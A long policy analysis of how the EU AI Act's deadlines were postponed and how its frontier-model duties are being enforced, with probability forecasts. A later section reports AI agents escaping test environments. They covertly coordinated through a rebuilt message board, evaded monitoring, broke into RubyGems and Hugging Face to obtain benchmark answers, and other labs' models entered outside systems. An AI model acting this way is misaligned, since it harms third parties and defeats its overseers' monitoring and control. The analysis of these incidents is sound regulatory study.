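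The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) confirms her earlier finding that the Commission's shortcomings together amounted to maladministration. The Commission allows exceptions to its rules for urgent proposals but doesn't define urgency. It had applied the term to situations as different as farmers' protests and its own leaders' political priorities. It kept poor records of its decisions to skip the usual steps and did not seek balanced views on the sustainability and farming proposals. For the sustainability proposal, it gave its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment.

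In its reply, the Commission insisted that it had objective reasons to act quickly. According to EU Reporter, it has also argued that its Better Regulation rules are not legally binding. It still agreed to consider clearer criteria for urgency, to record its reasons for any exception and to publish its supporting analysis within three months of a proposal. In April 2026 it listed possible criteria, including "political context".

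The European Ombudsman closed the cases in June but found these promises too vague and warned that urgent law-making could become the norm. She also doubted that publishing an analysis within three months was soon enough. Parliament and the Council passed the stop-the-clock directive on sustainability in seven weeks, so an analysis published at the three-month limit would have appeared after the vote.

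Her inquiry did not cover the AI proposal, for which the Commission also skipped a separate impact assessment, but for a different reason. It said the amendments were "technical in nature". This is hard to accept because, as Niestadt explains, the Commission's own guidance requires an assessment when it has a choice between policy options, and it could have chosen a shorter delay, a conditional one or none at all.

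The preparation was still more thorough than in the Ombudsman's cases. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national governments, lists three public consultations, a call for evidence and a panel of small firms. The Commission's supporting analysis, published with the wider digital package, estimated that the later dates would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, and that removing their duty regarding staff knowledge of AI would save another €223 million. A full impact assessment should have weighed these savings against the harm people might suffer during the delay. Without one, it is harder to say whether the delay moved policy towards or away from the public interest.

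Skipping an assessment is not itself a sign of capture. The Commission also skipped this step for its proposals on migrant smuggling, where there was hardly any regulated industry to favor.

### Late standards and the firms that help write them

The Commission's explanation for the delay is that, regardless of what companies wanted, the standards were late and many national authorities weren't in place. Governments were responsible for setting up those authorities, so they had their own reason to want more time.

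If legislators delayed the rules because standards were late, the delay should cover only the duties that depend on those standards. It roughly fits that pattern, since legislators postponed the high-risk rules but not the duties on general-purpose models, although the executives had asked them to postpone both. Late standards don't explain why legislators reduced the information in the public register or weakened the duty on staff knowledge.

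Those cuts fit a wider political programme. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, the Commission aims to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and 35% for smaller ones by 2030. Business groups may well have influenced that programme, but showing that they did would take evidence from well beyond the AI Act.

On the public evidence, the postponement does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Companies lobbied for the delay and probably made it more likely. But the standards were missing, the Commission had said before the July letter that it might accept a pause for that reason, and nobody has shown that it would have kept the August 2026 date without the lobbying. Carpenter and Moss admit that their test will miss some real cases of capture, so this result doesn't prove that the industry had little influence.

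The two explanations also overlap, because companies help write the standards. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies responsible for them, rely on committees of experts, many of whom work for companies. Companies have a strong reason to take part because the standards will shape what they must do to comply. Their engineers also know things about building AI systems that officials and campaigners usually don't.

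A reluctant member can slow down a committee that seeks consensus. But such committees can also be slow for innocent reasons, especially in a new field, and companies that want to sell high-risk systems have reason to want clear standards soon. The missed deadlines alone can't show whether a member deliberately delayed the work. Drafts, minutes and records of each expert's objections would be much better evidence.

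DigitalEurope and CCIA originally asked for the rules to apply no earlier than 12 months after standards or other guidance appeared. This would have created a serious conflict of interest because, with no final date, companies could have postponed their own duties by slowing the standards committees. The Commission's proposal limited this risk by setting latest dates. The final law fixed the dates, which removed the conflict except for the chance of another postponement.

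Companies also helped shape the rules for general-purpose models. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claim Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting of the voluntary code of practice, which helps developers comply. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to lead the work, and more than 1,000 people took part in feedback workshops. The duties on these models applied on schedule in August 2025, so industry involvement in drafting need not delay a law. If the campaigners are right about the companies' access, it is more likely to have affected what the code requires than when the duties applied.

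## What the record predicts for high-risk AI systems

The postponed deadline for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring is a year away, and the one for AI in regulated products is twenty months away. Parliament and the Council moved both dates because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. All three have made some progress since, but none is complete.

### Preparation at the end of 2026

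| What firms and regulators need | Originally due | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | April 2025, then August 2025 | One cited in October 2026, the rest in development |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | February 2026 | Draft by June 2026 |
| National authorities of both required types | August 2025 | In place in 9 of 27 countries by June 2026 |
| Notified bodies for AI | No set number | One accredited for biometric systems, no official count of designations |

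The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company follows to design, test and monitor its AI. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, describes it as the first standard supporting the AI Act and part of a broader suite. The bodies adopted it on 12 July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The presumption that a company following the standard meets the matching requirement has applied only since October.

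The standard doesn't specify how much bias testing is enough for a CV-screening tool. That belongs in the standards for Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which the European Commission also requested and which range from risk management to cybersecurity. In late October the European Parliament's research service listed all the remaining standards as in development. The first one reached the Official Journal 41 months after the Commission requested it. The others needn't take another 41 months, since the committees have presumably worked on them in parallel.

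Outsiders find it hard to tell why work on the AI standards is slow. The European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make sure that the standards bodies work more openly (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

The Commission's guidance is late too. Its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were due by 2 February 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *EU AI Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, reported a draft in mid-June. Without final guidelines, some firms can't be sure whether the rules cover their product.

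Each country must designate a notifying authority, which approves certifiers, and a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most countries behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the European Commission's list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, gave contact points for only 8 of the 27 countries. In an April copy of the list, three of the eight still awaited a final national decision, and neither Germany nor France appeared. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, reported that by 17 June nine countries had designated both types of authority, twelve were partway and six had designated neither.

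The Commission can take a country to court for missing the deadline, but governments got extra time of their own rather than more pressure. CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that they now have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision.

A country without a notifying authority can't designate certifiers. Early in 2026 the testing company DEKRA became the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric AI, according to BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog*. Accreditation confirms that a body is technically competent, but a government must still designate it. Team-NB, the association of medical device certifiers, has warned that a shortage of bodies able to review AI could hinder the Act (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*).

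### How medical devices looked at the same distance

In October 2022, nineteen months before the main deadline for medical devices, 36 notified bodies had issued almost 2,000 new certificates. Parliament and the Council still postponed the deadline five months later. Certification of AI in products has barely begun, with about the same amount of time left before its August 2028 deadline.

The most recent device certifier took 745 days to be designated. At that speed, an AI certifier would have had to apply by mid-July 2026 to be ready for August 2028, but the application must use the EU's list of AI types, which appeared only on 24 July.

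Parliament and the Council tried to shorten the process. A certifier can file one application for both the AI Act and a product law if that law provides for it, and it can reuse documents from earlier designations. But the temporary permission for existing product certifiers to assess high-risk AI expires in late January 2028, six months before the product rules apply. A certifier that waits until then to apply could still be waiting for approval when manufacturers need its assessments.

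Even so, a shortage of certifiers would do less immediate damage than it threatened to do with medical devices. Thousands of device certificates were about to lapse in 2024, but nothing similar happens in August 2028 because AI systems already on the market are exempt. Manufacturers would struggle to launch new products or redesign old ones, but hospitals could keep buying what they buy now.

The rules for sensitive uses have more in common with the GDPR. Apart from some makers of biometric systems, providers assess themselves, so they don't have to wait for an outside assessor. They can all declare compliance by December 2027, regardless of the quality of their systems.

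### Why the dates are fixed

The Commission first proposed that the rules for sensitive uses apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other adequate support were available, and the rules for products twelve months after. If it never confirmed this, the rules would still have applied on the dates that became law: 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that everything was ready, the hiring rules would have applied on 1 September, three months sooner than they will now. Any confirmation after 2 June would have changed nothing for sensitive uses, because the final date would have arrived first. Because most standards were unfinished in December 2026, the flexible deadline would probably have protected people only a few months sooner at best.

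In exchange, companies would have had to plan around a decision they couldn't predict, possibly with only six months' notice. Parliament and the Council preferred certainty, which the EU's drafting manual also recommends.

The drawback of a fixed date is that companies must comply even if the standard they need is never finished. The Commission can avoid this problem by writing common specifications itself. The deadline would then no longer depend on the standards committees, so it's somewhat surprising that the Commission hasn't made more use of this option.

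Neither version asked anything of the firms that benefit, unlike the 2023 extension for medical devices. Authorities therefore learn nothing about who is preparing.

Legislators would have found it hard to make the postponement conditional in July 2026, when the Commission hadn't cited any standards and many countries had no authority to receive applications. It would be easier now, because the one finished standard covers quality management, which the EU also required of device makers. If legislators postpone the rules again, they could limit the extra time to providers that have a quality management system in place.

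### One recruitment system in November, another in January

Suppose a company sells the first copy of its recruitment software to a supermarket chain on 15 November 2027, and a competitor sells the first copy of a very similar product on 15 January 2028. Both products rank job applicants, so both are high-risk.

Before it first sells its software, the competitor must assess the risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation and design the software so that people can oversee it. The first company has to do none of this. Because later copies of the same model are exempt too, an employer buying software in 2029 could choose between two products, only one of which had to meet the rules.

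The exemption also covers the employer, because it applies to "operators", which include companies that use an AI system. The supermarket chain would be exempt from the high-risk duties on users, such as assigning someone competent to oversee the software. Data protection and discrimination law apply to both products throughout, so a rejected applicant would still have some protection, but less documentation to help prove her case.

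A significant design change would end a product's exemption, but it isn't clear what counts as one for software built on a language model whose developer replaces it every few months. The original Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its initial conformity assessment, an assessment that exempt products never had. The Commission's planned guidelines on substantial modification will largely determine how long the exemption lasts in practice.

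A strict reading would bring most recruitment software under the rules within a year or two, but it would also make companies hesitate to fix a serious flaw if the fix meant redesigning the product. A loose reading would let a 2027 product change almost completely without having to comply. Either way, a company planning a launch in early 2028 has a reason to find one customer by the end of November 2027.

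The exemption will also reduce the pressure on legislators to postpone the deadline again, because no recruitment software has to leave the market on 2 December 2027. Cosmetics firms were in a similar position in 2013, and that deadline was not postponed.

### Narrowing so far, and the plan for medical devices

The changes the Digital Omnibus has already made look modest. It narrowed the definition of a safety component and cut the information in the public register. It also took some products out of the high-risk category if they need outside certification only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as their use of radio spectrum.

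The change for machinery matters more. Parliament and the Council moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The high-risk rules apply directly to products in Section A, but almost none of the Act applies to those in Section B, so the protection has to come from product law. The Commission must now add requirements to machinery law that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, human oversight, quality management and incident reporting. These requirements do not have to reflect Article 26, which covers companies that use high-risk systems. A factory that runs an AI-controlled press may therefore have fewer duties than if machinery had stayed in Section A, even if the Commission meets all its obligations.

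Eleven product laws remain in Section A. The European Commission proposed moving two of them, the medical device laws, to Section B in its December 2025 reform of the device rules. Medical devices probably account for a large share of the AI that needs outside certification, so this would be a bigger cut to Section A than removing machinery.

The same reform could also narrow the AI Act. Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* explains that some software would drop to a lower risk class. AI in a product counts as high-risk under this part of the Act only if the product needs outside certification, and most devices in the lowest class don't. Diagnostic software that fell into that class would leave the high-risk category even if medical devices stayed in Section A.

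Manufacturers reasonably complain that a second set of rules means more paperwork, since certifiers already examine the software in their devices. But in July 2026 Parliament and the Council wrote that the AI Act's requirements complement product law "without duplicating" it, because they address risks such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. If they are right, moving devices to Section B removes safeguards against these risks unless device law gains equivalent requirements.

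### Too little reform, or too much delay?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus did too little. She considers the requirements for high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU mainly gave itself more time and will face the same problem when the delay ends.

The medical device case partly supports this argument, because the Commission concluded that extra time hadn't fixed the underlying faults. But device makers had worked under their rules for years and could say what certification cost them. Hardly anyone has tried to comply fully with the AI Act's high-risk rules, so claims that they are too expensive are still forecasts, and cutting rules now would mean guessing which ones are the problem.

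The exemption strengthens the case of the consumer and digital rights groups that opposed the delay, because some of the lost protection will still be missing well after December 2027. Their case is weaker on enforcement, because people in several countries would have had no designated authority to complain to if the rules had applied in August 2026. A shorter delay, or one with conditions, would have met much of the groups' concern without creating this problem.

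Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks, which use AI to judge who gets a loan, welcomed the extra time. How firms are using that time is much less clear. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act's €35M Fines Hit Unprepared Firms August 2, 2026*, cites an April report from Vision Compliance and puts the share of unprepared enterprises at 78%. The article wrongly states that the high-risk rules began to apply in August 2026, so the figure deserves little trust. Even an accurate figure would reveal little, because most enterprises don't sell high-risk AI. The surveys before the GDPR had the same weakness.

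CMS advises its clients to keep preparing and not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause. A firm can list its AI systems without any standards, so one that still hasn't done so is probably waiting for reasons other than the lack of standards.

The argument for the first postponement can already be used for a further delay, and anyone who accepted it then will find it awkward to reject in 2027. DigitalEurope and CCIA wanted twelve months' notice, which would have required the standards for sensitive uses by 2 December 2026. That date has passed with only one of those standards in force.

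### What to expect in December 2027

The rules for sensitive uses will most likely apply on time, with a probability of about 55%, though this and the other percentages here are rough judgements. The best precedent is the cosmetics ban, which took effect before all the alternative tests were ready but let existing products stay on sale. The AI rules also let existing products stay on sale, and most providers of sensitive-use systems don't need a certifier. If the main standards for Articles 9 to 15, or common specifications in their place, appear in the Official Journal by June 2027, the probability should rise to around 75%. If the standard on bias is still missing in September, it should fall well below half.

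Even if the rules applied on time, they might not be strictly enforced, as the GDPR's first years showed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission already faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of AI Act enforcement. If the Commission took countries that still have no enforcement authority to court, that would be a good sign that it intends to enforce the rules.

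There is perhaps a 40% chance that the high-risk duties will be postponed a second time. Of the nine other duties compared earlier, legislators or officials postponed seven at least twice. That sample over-represents troubled laws, so it overstates the risk, but the share is too high to ignore. The closest case is the deforestation law, where the Commission's own preparations ran late and a second delay followed a year after the first.

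The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would need to propose a similar law by late March 2027 for it to take effect in time. A law that changed only the dates could pass faster, since the sustainability delay passed in seven weeks. If the Commission has proposed nothing by mid-October, a second postponement becomes unlikely. National authorities could still agree to enforce the rules leniently for a while, as financial supervisors did with pension funds and buy-ins.

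There is around a 65% chance that the rules for products will be narrowed further by August 2028. Machinery is the precedent, and the proposal for medical devices is already before Parliament and the Council. If Parliament votes this month to keep devices in Section A, the chance falls to perhaps 40%. No comparable proposal is pending for sensitive uses, and the chance of a substantial cut to those rules before December 2027 is about 25%.

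Colorado shows how that could happen. In 2024 the state passed a law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 its legislators failed to agree on changes and moved the date to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one, so the original duties never applied. The new law is due to apply in January 2027 and focuses on telling people when an automated system has affected a decision about them. Legislators were also under pressure from federal opposition to state AI laws, so this is weak evidence about the EU, but the EU's sustainability rules followed the same sequence.

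If a proposal in 2027 both moves the dates and reopens the content of Annex III, a large cut becomes the most likely outcome, and firms that have put off their preparations will have guessed correctly.

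## What the record predicts for frontier model obligations

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and no later law has moved that date. But the Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Before that year ended, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems.

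### Duties and dates

Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, and document the model for authorities and for companies that build on it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Providers of the most capable, or "frontier", models have extra duties because these models may pose systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others. The Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Providers must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over the model. They must also keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the AI Office without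 undue delay.

| Date | What changes for providers |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate, order changes and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply too |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The extra time for older models has an end date, and developers will have replaced most of those models by then, so it matters much less than the open-ended exemption for high-risk systems.

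The executives who wrote to the Commission in July 2025 wanted two more years for these duties as well as for the high-risk rules. A spokesperson for the European Commission (2025) answered that there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, because the law set the deadlines. The spokesperson said the same of the August 2026 deadline for the high-risk rules, which the Commission proposed to move in November 2025. A refusal made a year before a deadline is therefore a poor guide to whether it will move, though one made a few weeks before is more reliable, if only because passing a new law usually takes longer than that.

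### A code instead of standards

The European Parliament's research service found that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Commission instead points companies to the Code of Practice, a voluntary document with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can use the Code to show how it complies, but following it does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

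*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must find its own way to show compliance.

The EU applied its duties for general-purpose models on time without any standards, because the Commission had the Code as a substitute. This weakens the argument for postponing the high-risk rules until standards are ready. However, guidance for a small number of developers is easier to write than common specifications for every use of AI in hiring, policing and schools.

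The substitute also has gaps. Signatories must write a Safety and Security Framework that describes, among other things, who in the company oversees, owns and monitors systemic risks, and who provides assurance. Companies had no detailed checklist for this until late October 2026, almost fifteen months after the duties began to apply, when the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

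### The year without enforcement

The original Act included a year in which the obligations applied but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring them, so legislators did not have to postpone anything. For a company deciding how much to spend on compliance, the effect was still much like a one-year delay.

The Commission planned to fill the gap with advice from a panel of independent scientists, whose alerts could lead the AI Office to examine a model, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But it appointed the panel's 60 members only on 1 June 2026, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), so the panel did not exist for ten of the twelve months it was supposed to cover.

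Without powers or a panel, the AI Office depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. In 2026 European officials became concerned about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson could promise only to obtain access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August. Anthropic had offered the agency access by June, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, but the offer was voluntary.

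The Commission did not use the year to finish hiring either. According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so the enforcement powers took effect before those staff were in place.

### What companies produced in that year

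Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies complied. Under the Code, signatories give the AI Office their safety frameworks and a report on each model with systemic risk, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps manage the risks.

Much of the public evidence therefore comes from the companies themselves. Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported OpenAI's account of how its safety work fits the Code. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The account may well be accurate, because a company can follow every procedure in the Code and still fail to contain a model. But a regulator who had read only the account would have had little warning of the attack.

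An independent assessment would be more useful, but the EU has not yet decided who is qualified to make one. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on how skilled and independent outside evaluators should be.

The summary of training content is easier to check because anyone can see whether a company has published one. Many developers published thin summaries or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Some of the missing summaries may be for older models, which have until August 2027. Still, the result resembles the incomplete cookie notices on many websites after the GDPR.

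### Agents that left their tests

The duty to control systemic risks soon faced a practical test. In May 2026, some of OpenAI's agents entered RubyGems, a site where programmers download code. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said the agents were only trying to get internet access for harmless tasks.

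In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters recounts how two OpenAI employees explained the attack at a security conference. During an evaluation, copies of a model turned an internal software tool into a message board and shared ways to escape their isolated environment. OpenAI found the board and closed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. The agents then broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a benchmark. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026).

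OpenAI's monitoring did not catch any of this. Staff first noticed the coordination about two months later, when unusually heavy traffic caused an outage. The models acknowledged doing something illegitimate in some of their written reasoning, but OpenAI had no reliable way to find those passages among millions of runs.

Other developers then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 18 September Google said a Gemini model had done the same to three companies after guessing credentials it believed were part of the test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

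| 2026 | Incidents and disclosures | What EU institutions did |
|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents enter RubyGems | |
| 1 June | | The Commission appoints the scientific panel |
| 8 July | | The presidents of Parliament and the Council sign the Digital Omnibus |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins | |
| 2 August | | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
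| Late August | | The Commission sends its first formal requests for information |
| 18 September | Google discloses three break-ins | |
| October | | The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic become public |

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the July disclosures before they told the public, according to a Reuters report by Foo (2026). Reporting of other incidents has been less consistent. OpenAI filed no formal report on RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. It did report an incident from the spring, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission would not say when it received that report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

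The Act is also unclear about how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that in practice companies still decide how, when and what to report.

### From questions to investigations

The Commission used its new powers within a month. In late August it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they secure the models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. According to Euractiv, it also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Providers must answer such requests, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a second one.

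In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

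Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarised on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. It also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any EU-based organisations.

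Earlier enforcement might not have prevented the break-ins. If the Commission had held its powers from August 2025, it could have asked OpenAI how it contains agents well before they entered RubyGems. But OpenAI's own monitoring missed the problem, so even a functioning AI Office might not have asked the right question. The delay more clearly left the EU with less information, since the Commission sent its first binding questions about security more than three months after the RubyGems incident.

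### Does the Act cover testing?

The incidents happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to testing. He considers it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

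The Commission told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The two positions are compatible if the lifelong duty covers only models that a company eventually sells. In that case, a laboratory could keep a dangerous model for internal experiments and have no obligations to the Commission until the model escaped.

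The Hugging Face attack involved two OpenAI models. Küsters thinks it probably fell outside the duty to report serious incidents, on the grounds that the model involved was unreleased. But the Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, so OpenAI already had to secure it and report serious incidents. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) likewise argues that OpenAI had to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

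This distinction is strange, because two identical break-ins would have different legal consequences if only one of the models was already on sale, even though that makes no difference to the victims. Laboratories also run their riskiest tests before release, when they know least about what a model can do. The Commission's reading serves the law's purpose better, but Scannell's is closer to the wording, and a court may have to choose between them.

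Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, so a finding against the companies need not depend on the escape itself. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, recommended to Soares that regulators check whether companies kept the promises they made in the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. He also suggested that regulators could require limits on a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem. Such limits would do more to prevent another escape than recalling a model the developer has already replaced.

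### Which precedents carry over

Frontier developers, unlike medical device manufacturers, do not need a certificate from a notified body, so a shortage of certifiers could not justify a delay. Missing standards would be a weak reason for one, because the extra duties have applied without them for sixteen months. Those duties cover only a handful of companies, most of them wealthy, and the AI Office enforces the duties itself, without waiting for 27 governments.

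Online payments are the closest precedent. As with the frontier model obligations, the duty began to apply before supervisors enforced it, and compliance rose sharply once enforcement began. If frontier developers behave similarly, their reporting and security should improve noticeably during 2027. But payment supervisors demanded migration plans and counted compliant payments throughout. The AI Act required no such plan for its first year, and nobody has published a comparable measure of how safely laboratories run their tests. It will therefore be hard to tell whether an improvement in 2027 reflects safer practice or only better paperwork.

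The biocides review is a more worrying comparison, because a shortage of public staff has slowed it for years. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement. She wants them to concentrate on the few most capable developers. That seems right, and the biocides authorities never had that option because they had hundreds of substances to assess.

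A disadvantage of relying on one enforcer is that a government seeking leniency has only one institution to persuade. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Most of the leading frontier developers are American, so trade policy could slow enforcement even if the deadlines are not postponed.

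### How much changes in sixteen months

During a sixteen-month delay, a developer will probably replace its frontier model with a more capable one, whereas a hip implant stays the same product. Research by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited in a July 2026 Council of the EU document, found that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete without help has been doubling over months rather than years. If it doubled every six months, for example, it would quadruple during a year without enforcement and grow more than sixfold during a sixteen-month delay. Regulators who set a date based on today's models would be preparing for much weaker models than those in use when the obligations are enforced.

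Rapid change can also be a reason to wait. Legislators designed the AI Act around products that companies place on the market, before anyone had seen agents escape a test and attack another company. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act to Soares as "product legislation". A law written in 2027 could cover testing from the start. Küsters suggests a model from aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft.

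But waiting helps only if legislators learn something in the meantime and act on it. Parliament and the Council reopened the AI Act in 2026, but their amendment left the exemption for testing in place. Their presidents signed it on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If legislators had also postponed the frontier duties until they understood the technology better, the Commission would have had much weaker grounds for questioning OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn.

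The Act's requirements are also less outdated than its scope. The duty to reduce systemic risks is broad enough to include loss of control, and the Code's safety chapter already requires signatories to consider a model's autonomy and its use as an agent. The Commission can issue guidance on new risks without a new law, although it describes its views on agents as preliminary. Because AI changes so fast, a broad duty with details that regulators can update is better than precise rules that apply late. However, Parliament and the Council would have to change any exemption in the Act itself.

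### What to expect by the end of 2027

Legislators are unlikely to suspend the frontier duties (about a 5% chance). The duties already apply, so legislators can no longer delay their start, and the incidents have made a pause harder to defend. The August 2027 date for older models should also hold (about a 90% chance), because few developers would gain much from moving it.

Narrower duties are somewhat more likely, at around 15%. The cuts to sustainability reporting and to the duty to ensure staff understand AI show that legislators will weaken rules that companies already follow. American trade pressure is the most plausible cause. In the other direction, there is about a 60% chance that the Commission will clarify when companies must report incidents from testing, since it can probably do this through guidance.

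Enforcement is much less certain than the dates. The Commission will probably (about 80%) open formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of March 2027. The chance of a fine by the end of 2027 for failing to manage systemic risks is only about 20%. France fined Google within a year of when the GDPR began to apply, so a quick decision is possible. But the exemption gives the companies a serious legal defence, and the Commission may prefer binding promises to a long court case. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to influence how the Commission acts for years. After four months, the Commission had asked many questions but had not opened a formal case.
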